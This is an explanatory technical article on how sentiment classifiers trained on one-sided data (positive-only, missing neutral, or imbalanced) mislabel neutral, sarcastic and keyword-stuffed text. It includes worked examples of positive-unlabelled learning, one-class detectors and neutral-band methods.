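# Sentiment classifiers trained on one-sided data: how they fail on neutral, sarcastic and keyword-stuffed text

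## How a sentiment classifier learns, and what can change after training

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels text as positive, negative or, in some versions, neutral. Companies run these programs on customer reviews, support messages and social media posts. Most modern classifiers learn from examples. A developer collects labeled texts, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output mostly agrees with the labels.

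Training data are one-sided when they contain little or none of a kind of text that the classifier will receive in use. The missing kind may be complaints, sarcasm, or neutral text, which expresses no attitude ("The parcel came on Tuesday"). The classifier still labels such text, but the label is often wrong, and the classifier often assigns it a high probability.

### From words to a probability

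The simplest trainable classifiers count words. Zhang and LeCun (2015) built a typical one in *Text Understanding from Scratch*. They took the 5,000 most frequent words in their training data and recorded how often each occurred in a given text, ignoring word order. The review "Great sound, great price, no complaints" becomes a list of 5,000 numbers, with a 2 for "great", a 1 each for "sound", "price", "no" and "complaints", and a 0 for every other word.

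Each word has a weight, positive if the word speaks for a positive label and negative if it speaks against. Suppose the weights are +1.5 for "great", +0.1 for "sound", +0.2 for "price", −0.6 for "no" and −0.8 for "complaints", with a constant term of +0.1 that applies to every review (these figures are invented). The classifier multiplies each count by its weight and adds everything up:

z = 2 × 1.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.0

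The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5. A sum of 2.0 gives 0.88, so the output is 88% positive and, by subtraction, 12% negative.

"No complaints" is praise, but the classifier counts both words against the review. Here, two occurrences of "great" make up for that. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) observed in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* that word-count classifiers can do well on longer documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome". But when they negated 21 positive sentences, a classifier built on counts of word pairs detected the reversal only 19% of the time.

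Training sets the weights, which start at or near zero. For each labelled review, it computes p, subtracts it from the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), and changes each weight by a small multiple of that gap times the word's count. If the example review is labelled positive, the gap is 0.12, and the weight of "great" rises twice as much as the weight of "sound" because "great" appears twice as often. After many thousands of reviews, words common in praise and rare in complaints have positive weights, and words equally common in both have weights near zero. The weights therefore depend on the contrast between positive and negative reviews in the training data. Positive reviews alone provide no contrast, so they can't determine how the classifier should score other text.

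A fine-tuned language model replaces the counts with a list of numbers that represents the whole text, including word order and context, so "no complaints" can count as praise. Developers start from a model already trained on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on one task. In *DynaSent*, for example, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a "head", a final layer with one output for each of three labels, to the language model RoBERTa. The head computes one score per label from the list of numbers. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values add up to one. With two labels, this is the logistic function again, applied to the difference between the scores.

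Both designs share that last step, which matters more here than their differences. The classifier must divide all of its probability among the labels its developers gave it, even when none of them fits. The split depends only on the differences between the labels' scores. Say a rave review scores 8 for positive and 5 for negative, while a bus timetable scores −5 and −8. The timetable's scores are both very low, but the gap is three points for each text, so the output is 95% positive for both.

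### Where one-sided data come from

Reviews are a convenient source of training data because reviewers have already labelled them with stars, but most of the ratings are high. Of the 34.7 million Amazon reviews that Zhang and LeCun started from, 20.7 million (60%) had five stars and only 2.9 million (8%) had three. *Retail Market Analysis* (2025) counts about 100 million five-star ratings in a later Amazon collection that runs into 2023, and about 50 million other ratings. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and also found most of them at the positive end of the scale, with few in the middle. This is partly because people with a favourable opinion of a product were much more likely to post a review than people with a negative or moderate one, according to a Columbia Business School summary of the study.

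The builders of the standard research datasets corrected the imbalance between praise and complaint. They also, as a rule, threw away the middle.

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, collected 50,000 labelled film reviews from the site IMDb, half positive and half negative. A negative review has a score of 4 out of 10 or lower, a positive one 7 or higher, and reviews in between are absent. (Neutral reviews do appear in an extra set of 50,000, but those have no labels.)

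The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher and colleagues built, consists of sentences taken from 10,662 film-review snippets. The snippets already had labels, half positive and half negative, that reflected each writer's overall verdict on the film. When Socher and colleagues had people rate the sentences themselves, many turned out to be arguably neutral. The two-label version omits those sentences, about 20% of the data, and keeps 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) includes this version in its collection of language-understanding tests as SST-2.

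Zhang and LeCun labeled Amazon reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. They ignored three-star reviews because some "are not obviously negative or positive". They considered adding a neutral class but decided against it because they wanted classes of equal size, and there were so few three-star reviews that they would have had to shrink the other two classes.

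The rule for labelling Yelp reviews is less clear. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) says that one and two stars are negative and three and four are positive, which would leave out every five-star review and label lukewarm ones positive. "Three and four" is probably a slip for "four and five". The same paper says its Amazon set was built "similarly", and *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer* (2021) gives four and five stars as positive for Yelp. Davidg707 proposed the same correction in *Fix definition of positive/negative* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, has "3 and 4 positive" in its description, though it calls the reviews "highly polar" a few lines earlier. Under either rule, the dataset has no neutral label.

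Clear-cut examples produce cleaner labels, and equal classes make accuracy easy to interpret. But a two-label task rests on what Potts and colleagues call the "false presupposition that all texts convey binary sentiment", so a classifier trained on it has no output for text that is neither positive nor negative.

### Three grades of one-sidedness

In the extreme case, the training data contain only one class, such as positive reviews. A shop that saved its testimonials and deleted its complaints would have data like this.

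A missing neutral class, as in IMDb and SST-2, is much more common. A classifier trained on such data does learn to distinguish praise from complaint, and may do so very well, but it has no output for text that is neither. If the word "parcel" appeared in reviews mainly when a delivery had gone wrong, it would have a sizeable negative weight, which would apply equally to "The parcel came on Tuesday".

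The mildest form of one-sided training data is a dataset in which one class is rare. *Sentiment Analysis of Indonesian Spotify Reviews Using Machine Learning and BiLSTM* (2026) uses 70,155 app reviews, of which 68.4% are positive, 25.7% negative and 5.9% neutral. A classifier trained on these reviews has a neutral output and some neutral examples to learn from, but errors on neutral reviews add little to its total error, so training does little to remove them.

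A dataset can lack a type of text, or have very little of it, even when no label is missing or rare. For example, sarcastic complaints belong under "negative", but a dataset can have plenty of negative texts and hardly any sarcastic ones.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Write x for a text and y for its right label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives how often each text occurs together with each label, and it factors in two ways:

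p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

On the left, p(x) is the mix of texts and p(y|x) is the chance that a given label is correct for a given text. On the right, p(y) is the share of each label and p(x|y) is the mix of texts with a given label. Each of the usual kinds of shift changes one factor and keeps the other factor on the same side fixed.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a classifier trained on headphone reviews is given restaurant reviews, one of which contains the sentence "The soup came cold." The sentence would also be a complaint in a headphone review, but it never appeared in the training data, and the classifier has no useful weight for "soup" or "cold".

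Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Suppose nine in ten reviews were positive when a shop trained its classifier, but after it sells a faulty batch, only six in ten are. Complaints such as "Broke after two days" are worded as before, but there are more of them, so the correct probability that a given text is positive changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is positive are the overall odds of a positive review multiplied by how much likelier that text is among positive reviews than among negative ones. The overall odds have fallen from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six, so a text that used to have an 88% probability of being positive (odds of about 7.4) now has a probability of about 55%. To correct a word-count classifier, it is enough to lower the constant term by the natural logarithm of six, about 1.8, without changing any weights.

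A missing class looks like an extreme case of label shift, in which a label's share of the training data was zero. The correction for label shift multiplies each label's predicted probability by its new share divided by its training share. For "neutral", that means dividing by zero, and a two-label classifier has no probability of "neutral" to multiply.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same features call for a different label. "Very quiet" is praise for a dishwasher and a complaint about a loudspeaker. A classifier trained on reviews of kitchen appliances learns a positive weight for "quiet", which pushes its predictions toward the wrong label on reviews of audio equipment. Unlike "soup" in the restaurant example, "quiet" is a familiar word from training.

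### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal a missing class

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, meaning texts from the same source that they kept out of training. Even simple methods do well on such tests. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun's word-count classifier, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, mislabelled 7.76% of held-out reviews in the Yelp polarity set and 9.60% in the Amazon one. In *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*, Gosai, De and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy on standard film-review benchmarks rose from about 82% for early word-count methods to 97–98% for large language models. They also caution that an even split between positive and negative reviews may not match what people post.

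The trouble is the order of operations. The builders discard the neutral texts first and divide the remainder into training and test sets afterwards, so whatever is missing from one is missing from the other. If a share q of the texts in use is neutral, then

accuracy in use = (1 − q) × accuracy on positive and negative text + q × accuracy on neutral text

The held-out test measures accuracy on positive and negative texts. It doesn't measure accuracy on neutral texts or the share of texts in use that are neutral (q). A two-label classifier gets every neutral text wrong, because it can only label a text positive or negative. The Yelp classifier got 92.24% of its held-out texts right. If positive and negative texts are as easy in use as they were in the test, its accuracy falls to about 74% when a fifth of the texts in use are neutral, and to about 46% when half are. The held-out figure is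 92.24% in either case, and a larger test set from the same source would only measure it more precisely.

A rare class appears in held-out data, but overall accuracy can hide a model's errors on it. *Benchmarking Logistic Regression, SVM, Naive Bayes, and IndoBERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which uses Indonesian product reviews, warns that a model can reach high accuracy by favouring the dominant class. On the Spotify reviews, a classifier that labelled every positive and negative review correctly but never returned "neutral" would be 94.1% accurate.

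Researchers therefore often report F1, which they compute separately for each label. Precision is the share of a label's predictions that are right, recall is the share of its true cases that the classifier finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is low if either number is low. A program that labelled every Spotify review positive would have an accuracy of 68.4%, but its F1 would be 0.81 for "positive" and zero for the other two labels, an average of 0.27. On Yelp test reviews, the three-label classifier of Potts and colleagues had F1 scores (out of 100) of 90.5 for positive, 89.1 for negative and 59.4 for neutral, though the three-star reviews they used as neutral examples are a doubtful substitute for neutral text. F1 cannot measure performance on a label that is missing from the test data, because recall cannot be computed without true cases.

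Models trained on a single class need a different measure. A one-class detector scores how unlike its training class a text is, and the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random abnormal text scores higher than a random normal one. If two abnormal texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the abnormal text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, but it does depend on which abnormal texts the tester chose, and these must come from outside the training data.

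## A classifier trained only on positive reviews

Suppose a shop keeps its testimonials, deletes its complaints, and trains a two-label classifier on what remains. The training data also lacks neutral text and sarcasm, and every label is "positive". Few published experiments use data this one-sided, but the outcome follows from the training rule alone.

### A score that can only rise

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier's probabilities fit the labels. For a review labelled positive, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of "positive". In terms of the sum z that a word-count classifier computes, this is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which falls whenever z rises and never reaches zero. If the data included negative reviews, their loss would rise with z, and training would settle where the two effects balance. With only positive reviews, raising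 z always reduces the total loss.

The constant term shows this most simply. Leave out the words, start the constant at 0 and use a step size of 1, so that each step adds 1 − p:

0 + (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

0.50 + (1 − 0.62) = 0.88

0.88 + (1 − 0.71) = 1.17

If none of a text's words occurred in training, the classifier's output depends only on the constant. The probability of "positive" for such a text is 0.62 after the first training step, 0.71 after the second and 0.76 after the third. The constant keeps growing by smaller and smaller amounts, roughly like the natural logarithm of the number of steps, so it is about 6.9 after a thousand steps (99.9% positive) and about 13.8 after a million.

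Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss. If the penalty also covers the constant, training converges, with a positive constant and no negative weights. The classifier is then less confident but still labels everything positive.

A fine-tuned language model also ends up predicting "positive" for every text. Each training step raises the score for "positive" and lowers the score for "negative", and the model can widen that gap for all texts at once, regardless of what they say. It may well have learned to recognize complaints from its earlier training on general text, but nothing in the new data rewards it for using that knowledge. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021), which deals with items that can have several labels, calls this outcome the degenerate "always predict positive" solution.

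Adding the words back gives the classifier a weight for each word as well as the constant. Suppose the shop has four testimonials: "Great sound, great price", "Love the sound", "The parcel came early" and "Love it, great battery". All weights start at 0, and each step raises a word's weight by the average, over the four reviews, of (1 − p) times the word's count. After three steps the constant is 0.84. The weights are 0.59 for "great", 0.44 for "the", 0.42 for "love", 0.41 for "sound", 0.23 for "parcel", "came" and "early", 0.21 for "it" and "battery", and 0.19 for "price".

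None of these weights is negative, because no review lowered one. Each weight mostly reflects how often its word occurred. "The" has a slightly higher weight than "love", though each occurs in two reviews.

Four new reviews then get the following scores:

| Review | Kind of text | Sum | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great battery" | sincere praise | 1.64 | 84% |
| "The parcel came on Tuesday" | neutral | 1.74 | 85% |
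| "Great, the battery died" | sarcastic | 2.08 | 89% |
| "Great great great love love, avoid" | keyword-stuffed | 3.45 | 97% |

The classifier rates all four reviews positive, and the sincere praise scores lowest. The sarcastic review contains both words of the sincere one plus "the", so it has to score higher. "Died" and "avoid" never occurred in training, so they don't affect the score. Even "Broke after two days", in which every word is new, scores 70% from the constant alone.

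If the shop holds back some of its testimonials as a test set, the classifier's accuracy and its F1 for "positive" on that set are both 100% after the first training step and stay there. A developer who stops training when the held-out score stops improving would stop almost at once, with a classifier that has only learned to return "positive".

### Why more testimonials do not help

A larger set of positive reviews would not fix this problem. Training on a million instead of four might teach the classifier more about what praise looks like, but it would still not determine what the classifier should do with other kinds of text.

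A training set of only positive reviews doesn't show whether neutral text should count as positive. For example, suppose two shops receive the same messages. One wants praise for its website, so it counts "The parcel came on Tuesday" as not positive. The other only wants to catch angry customers, so it counts the same message as positive. If both save only glowing testimonials, their training sets are identical, and any training procedure produces the same classifier for both (or, if it involves chance, the same mix of possible classifiers). That classifier's answer about the parcel is wrong for one of the shops. Over neutral text as a whole, its accuracies at the two shops add up to 100%, so it can't be above 50% at both. Collecting more testimonials wouldn't help, because the two training sets would still be identical.

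The second shop's positive examples include no neutral messages. If the saved reviews were a fair sample of everything the shop counts as positive, this would be evidence that it doesn't count neutral messages as positive, since some should otherwise have appeared. But the reviews are not a fair sample, and the training set doesn't record how they were chosen, so any assumption about that has to come from outside the data.

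*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts Natarajan's 1987 result in learning theory that even half-planes are not learnable from positive examples alone. A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line. A word-count classifier with a two-word vocabulary has this form, because it labels a text positive if the two counts fall on one particular side of a line. Positive examples don't show how far beyond them the line lies.

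#### Reweighting has nothing to work on

Developers can also apply the correction for label shift during training, by giving each training example the weight

w(y) = p_test(y) / p_train(y)

For the shop whose positive reviews fell from nine in ten to six in ten, the weights are 0.67 for each positive review and 4 for each negative one. If only 1% of the training reviews had been negative, each of those would need a weight of 40. At 0%, the ratio again divides by zero, and there are no negative reviews to weight.

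Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, make this condition explicit. Their method estimates the new mix of labels without any labelled new data. It first measures how often the classifier returns each label for texts of each true class, then counts the labels it returns on new texts, and solves for the mix that would produce those counts. Suppose a classifier returns "positive" for 90% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, and for 62% of this month's reviews. If q is the share that are really positive, then

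0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.62

and q is 0.6. The method requires every class that occurs in use to occur in training too, and it requires the classifier's outputs to differ between classes in a way that makes the equation solvable.

The shop's classifier fails on both counts. It returns "positive" for everything, so the equation becomes q + (1 − q) = 1, which is true for any q. Lipton and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the mix of true labels has changed if and only if the mix of predicted labels has. But the shop's classifier predicts the same labels in a good month and in a month when every product breaks, so a monitor based on its predictions would also fail to detect the change.

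### One-class detectors

A developer who has only positive reviews can measure how much a new text differs from them, rather than trying to tell praise from complaint. A language model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A one-class detector then scores the new embedding against those of the training texts. One common detector, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), uses the distance to the k-th closest training text. If k = 3 and the three closest texts are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score is 0.5. A one-class support vector machine (OCSVM) instead fits a boundary around the region where most training texts lie. ECOD, a simpler method, takes each number in the embedding separately and measures how extreme it is compared with the training texts' values.

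None of these has the runaway constant, because a distant text gets a high score however long training lasts. This helps only if complaints are in fact distant from praise.

Xiao and Fan (2026) tested this on the two film-review datasets, IMDb and SST-2, in *TEXT-ADBENCH*, a benchmark that first appeared in July 2025. For each dataset, they trained detectors on 10,000 positive texts alone and treated negative texts as abnormal. The test sets held 40,000 IMDb reviews and 58,078 SST-2 texts. Most of the SST-2 texts are presumably phrases cut from sentences, since the two-label treebank has only 9,613 sentences. Neither the training sets nor the test sets included neutral text.

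They combined 33 embeddings with ten detectors, and the table gives AUROC for some of the 330 combinations. GloVe and BERT are older language models. For the open models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, the table shows results for versions with additional supervised training for embedding text, with each text's embedding averaged over its words.

| Embedding | IMDb: OCSVM | IMDb: KNN | IMDb: ECOD | SST-2: OCSVM | SST-2: KNN | SST-2: ECOD |
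|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| OpenAI, large | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The best AUROC was 0.85 on SST-2 and 0.73 on IMDb. Averaged over all 330 combinations, AUROC was 0.62 on SST-2 and 0.50 on IMDb, so detectors trained on ten thousand favourable IMDb film reviews were on average no better than chance at spotting unfavourable ones.

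The shop also can't tell which method would give it the best figures, because that takes labelled negative reviews and it has none. Xiao and Fan needed them to find out that KNN works with OpenAI's large embedding and ECOD doesn't. The 0.31 in the bottom row, for example, means that 69% of the time, a random complaint scored as more typical of praise than a random piece of praise did. Flipping the score would give a fairly useful detector, but the shop would need some complaints to discover that the score needs flipping.

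Even an AUROC of 0.73 isn't very useful in practice. Suppose the scores of praise and complaints follow bell curves of the same width, and the shop sets a threshold that flags 5% of positive reviews. The classifier would then catch about 22% of complaints with an AUROC of 0.73, and about 43% with an AUROC of 0.85.

The same tools do far better when the abnormal texts are about a different topic. On one test built from Wikipedia entries, where the normal texts came from one category and the abnormal ones from four others, KNN with OpenAI's large embedding reached 0.999. The average over all 330 combinations was 0.89. Distance between embeddings therefore mostly measures difference in topic. Two reviews of the same film share a subject, vocabulary and style, and the verdict is a small part of their embeddings. This may also be why SST-2 was easier than IMDb, since a phrase of a few words contains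 little besides the opinion, while a full review also retells the plot.

Xiao and Fan also tried a different approach on smaller samples. They put 100 positive texts into a prompt and had a language model rate how abnormal each of ten new texts was, from 0 to 1. The prompt listed topic, intent, style, meaning and several other kinds of deviation, but not sentiment. Mistral 7B reached 0.73 on IMDb and 0.82 on SST-2. Detectors that used embeddings from Mistral and Llama 3 got between 0.48 and 0.56 on the same samples. On the Wikipedia test the order was reversed, with 0.52 and 0.57 for the two prompted models and at least 0.92 for the detectors. (Llama 3 scored exactly 0.50 on IMDb, which is what a model gets if it rates every text the same. A hundred full reviews may simply have been too long for it, since its limit is a quarter of Mistral's.)

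Xiao and Fan conclude that prompted models are good at detecting shifts in sentiment and embedding detectors are good at detecting shifts in distribution. That seems right, but the prompted model didn't learn only from positive reviews. Its general training data included many complaints, so the hundred examples only had to indicate which distinction mattered.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Besides testimonials, most shops have an inbox full of unlabelled messages, some of which are complaints. Positive-unlabelled learning trains on labelled examples of one class, here called the target class, and unlabelled examples of every class. For the shop, the target class is positive reviews.

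The crudest way to use the inbox is to treat every unlabelled message as negative. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* describes this as perhaps the most common approach when all the known labels are positive, but notes that some of the supposed negatives are really positive. The approach does stop the classifier from learning to give every message the same high score, because the unlabelled messages now push scores down.

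*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows how to correct the resulting scores. Let y = 1 if a text is positive, and s = 1 if someone labelled it. A classifier that separates labelled from unlabelled texts estimates p(s=1|x), the chance that text x is labelled, but the shop wants p(y=1|x), the chance that it is positive.

Two assumptions connect them. Only target-class texts ever get a label, and each of them is equally likely to get one. Call that likelihood c, the labelled share of the target class. A text has a label only if it is positive and someone picked it, so

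p(s=1|x) = p(y=1|x) × c

and therefore

p(y=1|x) = p(s=1|x) / c

Suppose the shop has labelled a fifth of its positive reviews, so c = 0.2, and the classifier gives a message a 0.15 chance of having a label. The message is probably positive, because 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. Of 100 messages like this one, 75 are positive, and the shop has labelled a fifth of those, which is 15. The uncorrected score should never exceed 0.2, and the cut-off for calling a text positive is 0.1 instead of 0.5. Dividing by c doesn't change the order of the texts, so a shop that only wants to rank its messages can skip that step.

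The correction can also be applied during training. Of the same 100 messages, 85 are unlabelled, and 60 of those (71%) are positive. Elkan and Noto run a second round of training in which each unlabelled example appears twice, once as positive and once as negative. In this case, the positive copy gets a weight of 0.71 and the negative copy a weight of 0.29.

The shop usually won't know c, but can estimate it by averaging the classifier's scores over held-out labelled reviews. This works because a text that is certainly positive should score exactly c. In an artificial test with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, Elkan and Noto labelled 20% of the positives and estimated c as 0.193 from just 20 held-out examples. If some labelled reviews use wording that unhappy customers also use, those reviews score below c and the estimate is too low.

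*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) explains that newer methods build the correction into the loss. The loss on negative texts can't be measured directly, but it can be found by subtraction. For example, if every text is treated as negative, the average loss might be 1.0 over the whole inbox and 1.5 over the labelled positives. If 60% of the inbox is positive, those hidden positives account for 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 of the 1.0, and the remaining 0.1 comes from texts that really are negative.

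With neural networks, that remainder can fall far below zero, even though a true loss is never negative. A large network can memorise the labelled reviews and raise their scores without limit, and every increase makes the subtracted term larger. This is the same runaway score problem with a different cause. The usual fix is to replace a negative remainder with zero.

These methods work well on film reviews. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) simulated the task by hiding labels on IMDb reviews and fine-tuning BERT, and six methods reached between 85.9% and 87.6% accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews. For comparison, under the bell-curve assumption used above, a one-class detector with an AUROC of 0.73 would be right about 67% of the time at best on an even mix. In a test where half the unlabelled reviews were positive, the paper's own method estimated that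 share to within one percentage point, while the least accurate method was off by 12 points. Some of the paper's accuracy figures are slightly inflated, because it used labelled positive and negative reviews to choose the best point to stop training methods prone to overfitting. Neither the unlabelled data nor the test set included neutral reviews.

#### When only the enthusiastic reviews have labels

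We can tell the two shops apart because we assume that the labelled examples are a random sample of their class. If neutral messages counted as positive, that sample would include some of them. Otherwise, they appear only in the inbox, and the classifier learns a low score for them.

People save the most enthusiastic reviews as testimonials, so testimonials are not a random sample of positive reviews. Suppose half of a shop's positive reviews are raves and half are mild ("Does the job"), and it has labelled 35% of the raves but only 5% of the mild ones. Overall, 20% of the positive reviews are labelled, so c is still 0.2. A mild review that is certainly positive has a 0.05 chance of being labelled, so the formula puts its probability of being positive at only 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. A rave that is certainly positive gets 0.35 / 0.2 = 1.75, which is at least a warning sign, since a probability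 can't exceed 1.

The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose customers mean "Just great" sincerely three times in ten, and the shop saves the sincere ones as often as it saves other raves. The chance of a label is then 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, and the corrected figure is 0.53. A phrase that is usually sarcastic therefore passes as positive and ranks above "Does the job" from a satisfied customer.

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020), a survey of the field, describes a milder case. If the chance of a label depends only on how clearly positive a text is, and rises with it, the scores still rank texts correctly, though their values are wrong. This condition doesn't hold if enthusiastic reviews are more likely to be labeled, because a review such as "Does the job" can be clearly positive without being enthusiastic.

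If the shop knows how often it labels each kind of positive review, it can divide by that rate instead of the overall average. The mild review then gets 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 and "Just great" gets 0.105 / 0.35 = 0.3, both correct. Otherwise, it needs some other assumption. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, assume that the chance of a label depends on some of an example's features and estimate it along with the classifier. In their experiments, this outperformed methods that assume random labelling.

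Sarcasm can also break the other assumption, that no negative text gets a label. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) covers how to check for random labelling but takes this other assumption as given. An employee skimming for the word "great" could easily save "Great, the battery died" as a testimonial. If one in ten such complaints ends up among the testimonials, the formula gives them a 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 probability of being positive, when the correct probability is 0.

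It is hard to know how often these problems spoil results, because most studies avoid them by design. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviewed 51 papers that proposed such methods. In 42 of them, the researchers took fully labelled data and hid some of the labels, as in the IMDb experiment. That lets them measure accuracy properly, but if they hide labels at random, the assumption of random labelling is automatically true. On real unlabelled data, the usual performance figures are estimates that depend on this assumption, which Zavitsanos and Paliouras call strong and usually unrealistic.

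### The four reviews again

Neither the benchmark for one-class detectors nor the IMDb experiment tested neutral, sarcastic or keyword-stuffed text separately, so the claims below are inferences from how the methods work.

Both methods should handle "Great battery" correctly. A one-class detector would accept it because it is close to the testimonials, and a positive-unlabelled classifier would classify it as positive because it resembles the labelled reviews more than the rest of the inbox.

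How a classifier treats the neutral message "The parcel came on Tuesday" depends on which testimonials the shop has saved. If they are all about sound quality, a one-class detector might flag the message, but it would also flag "The parcel came early", which is praise. If a few are about delivery, it would probably accept both as positive. A positive-unlabelled classifier is more likely to handle the neutral message correctly, provided the inbox contains plenty of plain delivery messages and the testimonials don't. However, it would label the message "not positive", the same label it gives complaints. Separating neutral messages from complaints would require labelled examples of at least one of them.

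"Great, the battery died" is probably the hardest example for a one-class detector, because it shares its topic and most of its words with sincere praise. Positive-unlabelled learning can help if the inbox holds enough complaints for "died" to acquire a negative weight. "Just great" contains no word typical of complaints, so the method can only be as good as the shop's labelling in that case.

With "Great great great love love, avoid", the advantage probably switches to the one-class detector. The text is barely a sentence, and embedding distance can pick up odd style, so the detector may well flag it. A positive-unlabelled classifier that counts words would find three "greats" and two "loves" and rank the review near the top, unless similar spam was already common in the inbox. A spammer who worked the same words into fluent sentences might get past both.

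## Neutral posts and reviews given to a positive-or-negative classifier

Most of the standard research datasets contain praise and complaint but no neutral text. Developers have a simple way to handle neutral text without neutral training examples, which is to count any score close to the boundary between positive and negative as "neutral". This assumes that neutral text lies halfway between praise and complaint, so its score should fall near the boundary.

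In *The importance of neutral examples for learning sentiment*, Koppel and Schler (2006) tested this assumption on two collections. One has 1,974 posts about television, of which 658 are neutral, meaning factual, like "The finale airs at nine" (an invented example). The other has 4,017 product reviews, in which "neutral" means three stars.

Three-star reviews are usually mixed rather than neutral. Martín-Valdivia, Montejo-Ráez and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Classify Neutral Examples from Positive and Negative Opinions*, reproduce one in which the reviewer recommends a camera for being small, rugged and waterproof, then complains at length about its pictures. In a collection from the review site Epinions, 14 of the 20 three-star reviews carried the tag "non-recommended" and the other six "recommended".

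### A band around the boundary

Koppel and Schler used a linear support vector machine. Like the word-count classifier described earlier, it adds up weighted word counts and a constant, but it doesn't turn the sum into a probability. A sum above zero means "positive" and a sum below zero means "negative", so the boundary is where the sum is zero. Training finds the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest training texts on either side, with a penalty for texts that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side.

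A text's signed distance from the boundary is

d = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

where w · x is the weighted sum of the word counts, b is the constant and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the classifier knows only three words, with weights of +2 for "love", −2 for "boring" and +1 for "finale", and the constant is 0 (again, invented figures). Then ‖w‖ = √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3.

| Post | Right label | Sum | Signed distance |
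|---|---|---|---|
| "Love it" | positive | 2 | 0.67 |
| "The finale airs at nine" | neutral | 1 | 0.33 |
| "The finale was boring" | negative | −1 | −0.33 |

Without a neutral band, the classifier labels the factual post positive. A band from −0.4 to 0.4 corrects that, but the classifier then labels the complaint about the finale neutral.

The result was much the same with the real posts. Koppel and Schler used the best possible band, which a developer could find only with labelled neutral posts. In the television collection, the band correctly identified 272 of the 658 neutral posts, but three-way accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 54.8%, a net gain of about 42 posts. The band must therefore also have labelled as neutral about 230 positive and negative posts that the classifier had labelled correctly. It did only slightly better on product reviews, raising accuracy from 60.0% to 63.0%, though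 mixed reviews might be expected to suit a band because their praise and complaints should roughly cancel out.

### Why neutral text isn't always near the boundary

The weights reflect only how praise differs from complaints, so "finale" gets a positive weight if a show's fans happened to mention the finale more than its critics did, no matter how common the word is in factual posts.

A factual post can score far from zero even though these accidental weights may well average out to zero. If a post has n words whose weights all have size 0.1 and random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1 × √n away from zero. For 100 words that is 1, as far from zero as the complaint in the table, and the sum could be positive or negative.

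A classifier trained on praise and complaint is unlikely to give "but" a large weight in either direction, so it makes little use of one of the best clues that a review is mixed. Wiegand and Klakow (2010), in *Predictive Features for Detecting Indefinite Polar Sentences*, compared one-sentence three-star reviews with one-sentence reviews that had one or five stars. A rule based only on words such as "but" and "although" told the two groups apart with 73% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

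Some evidence suggests that neutral text falls between positive and negative. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, had 83 people label over 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages. In nearly all the languages, people found it harder to tell neutral from positive or negative than to tell positive from negative, which suggests that they think of neutral as the middle of a scale. *A Trainable Centrality Framework for Modern Data* (2025) mapped 1,000 tweets using the internal representations of a language model fine-tuned on SST-2, which lacks neutral sentences. The neutral tweets lay between the positive and negative ones.

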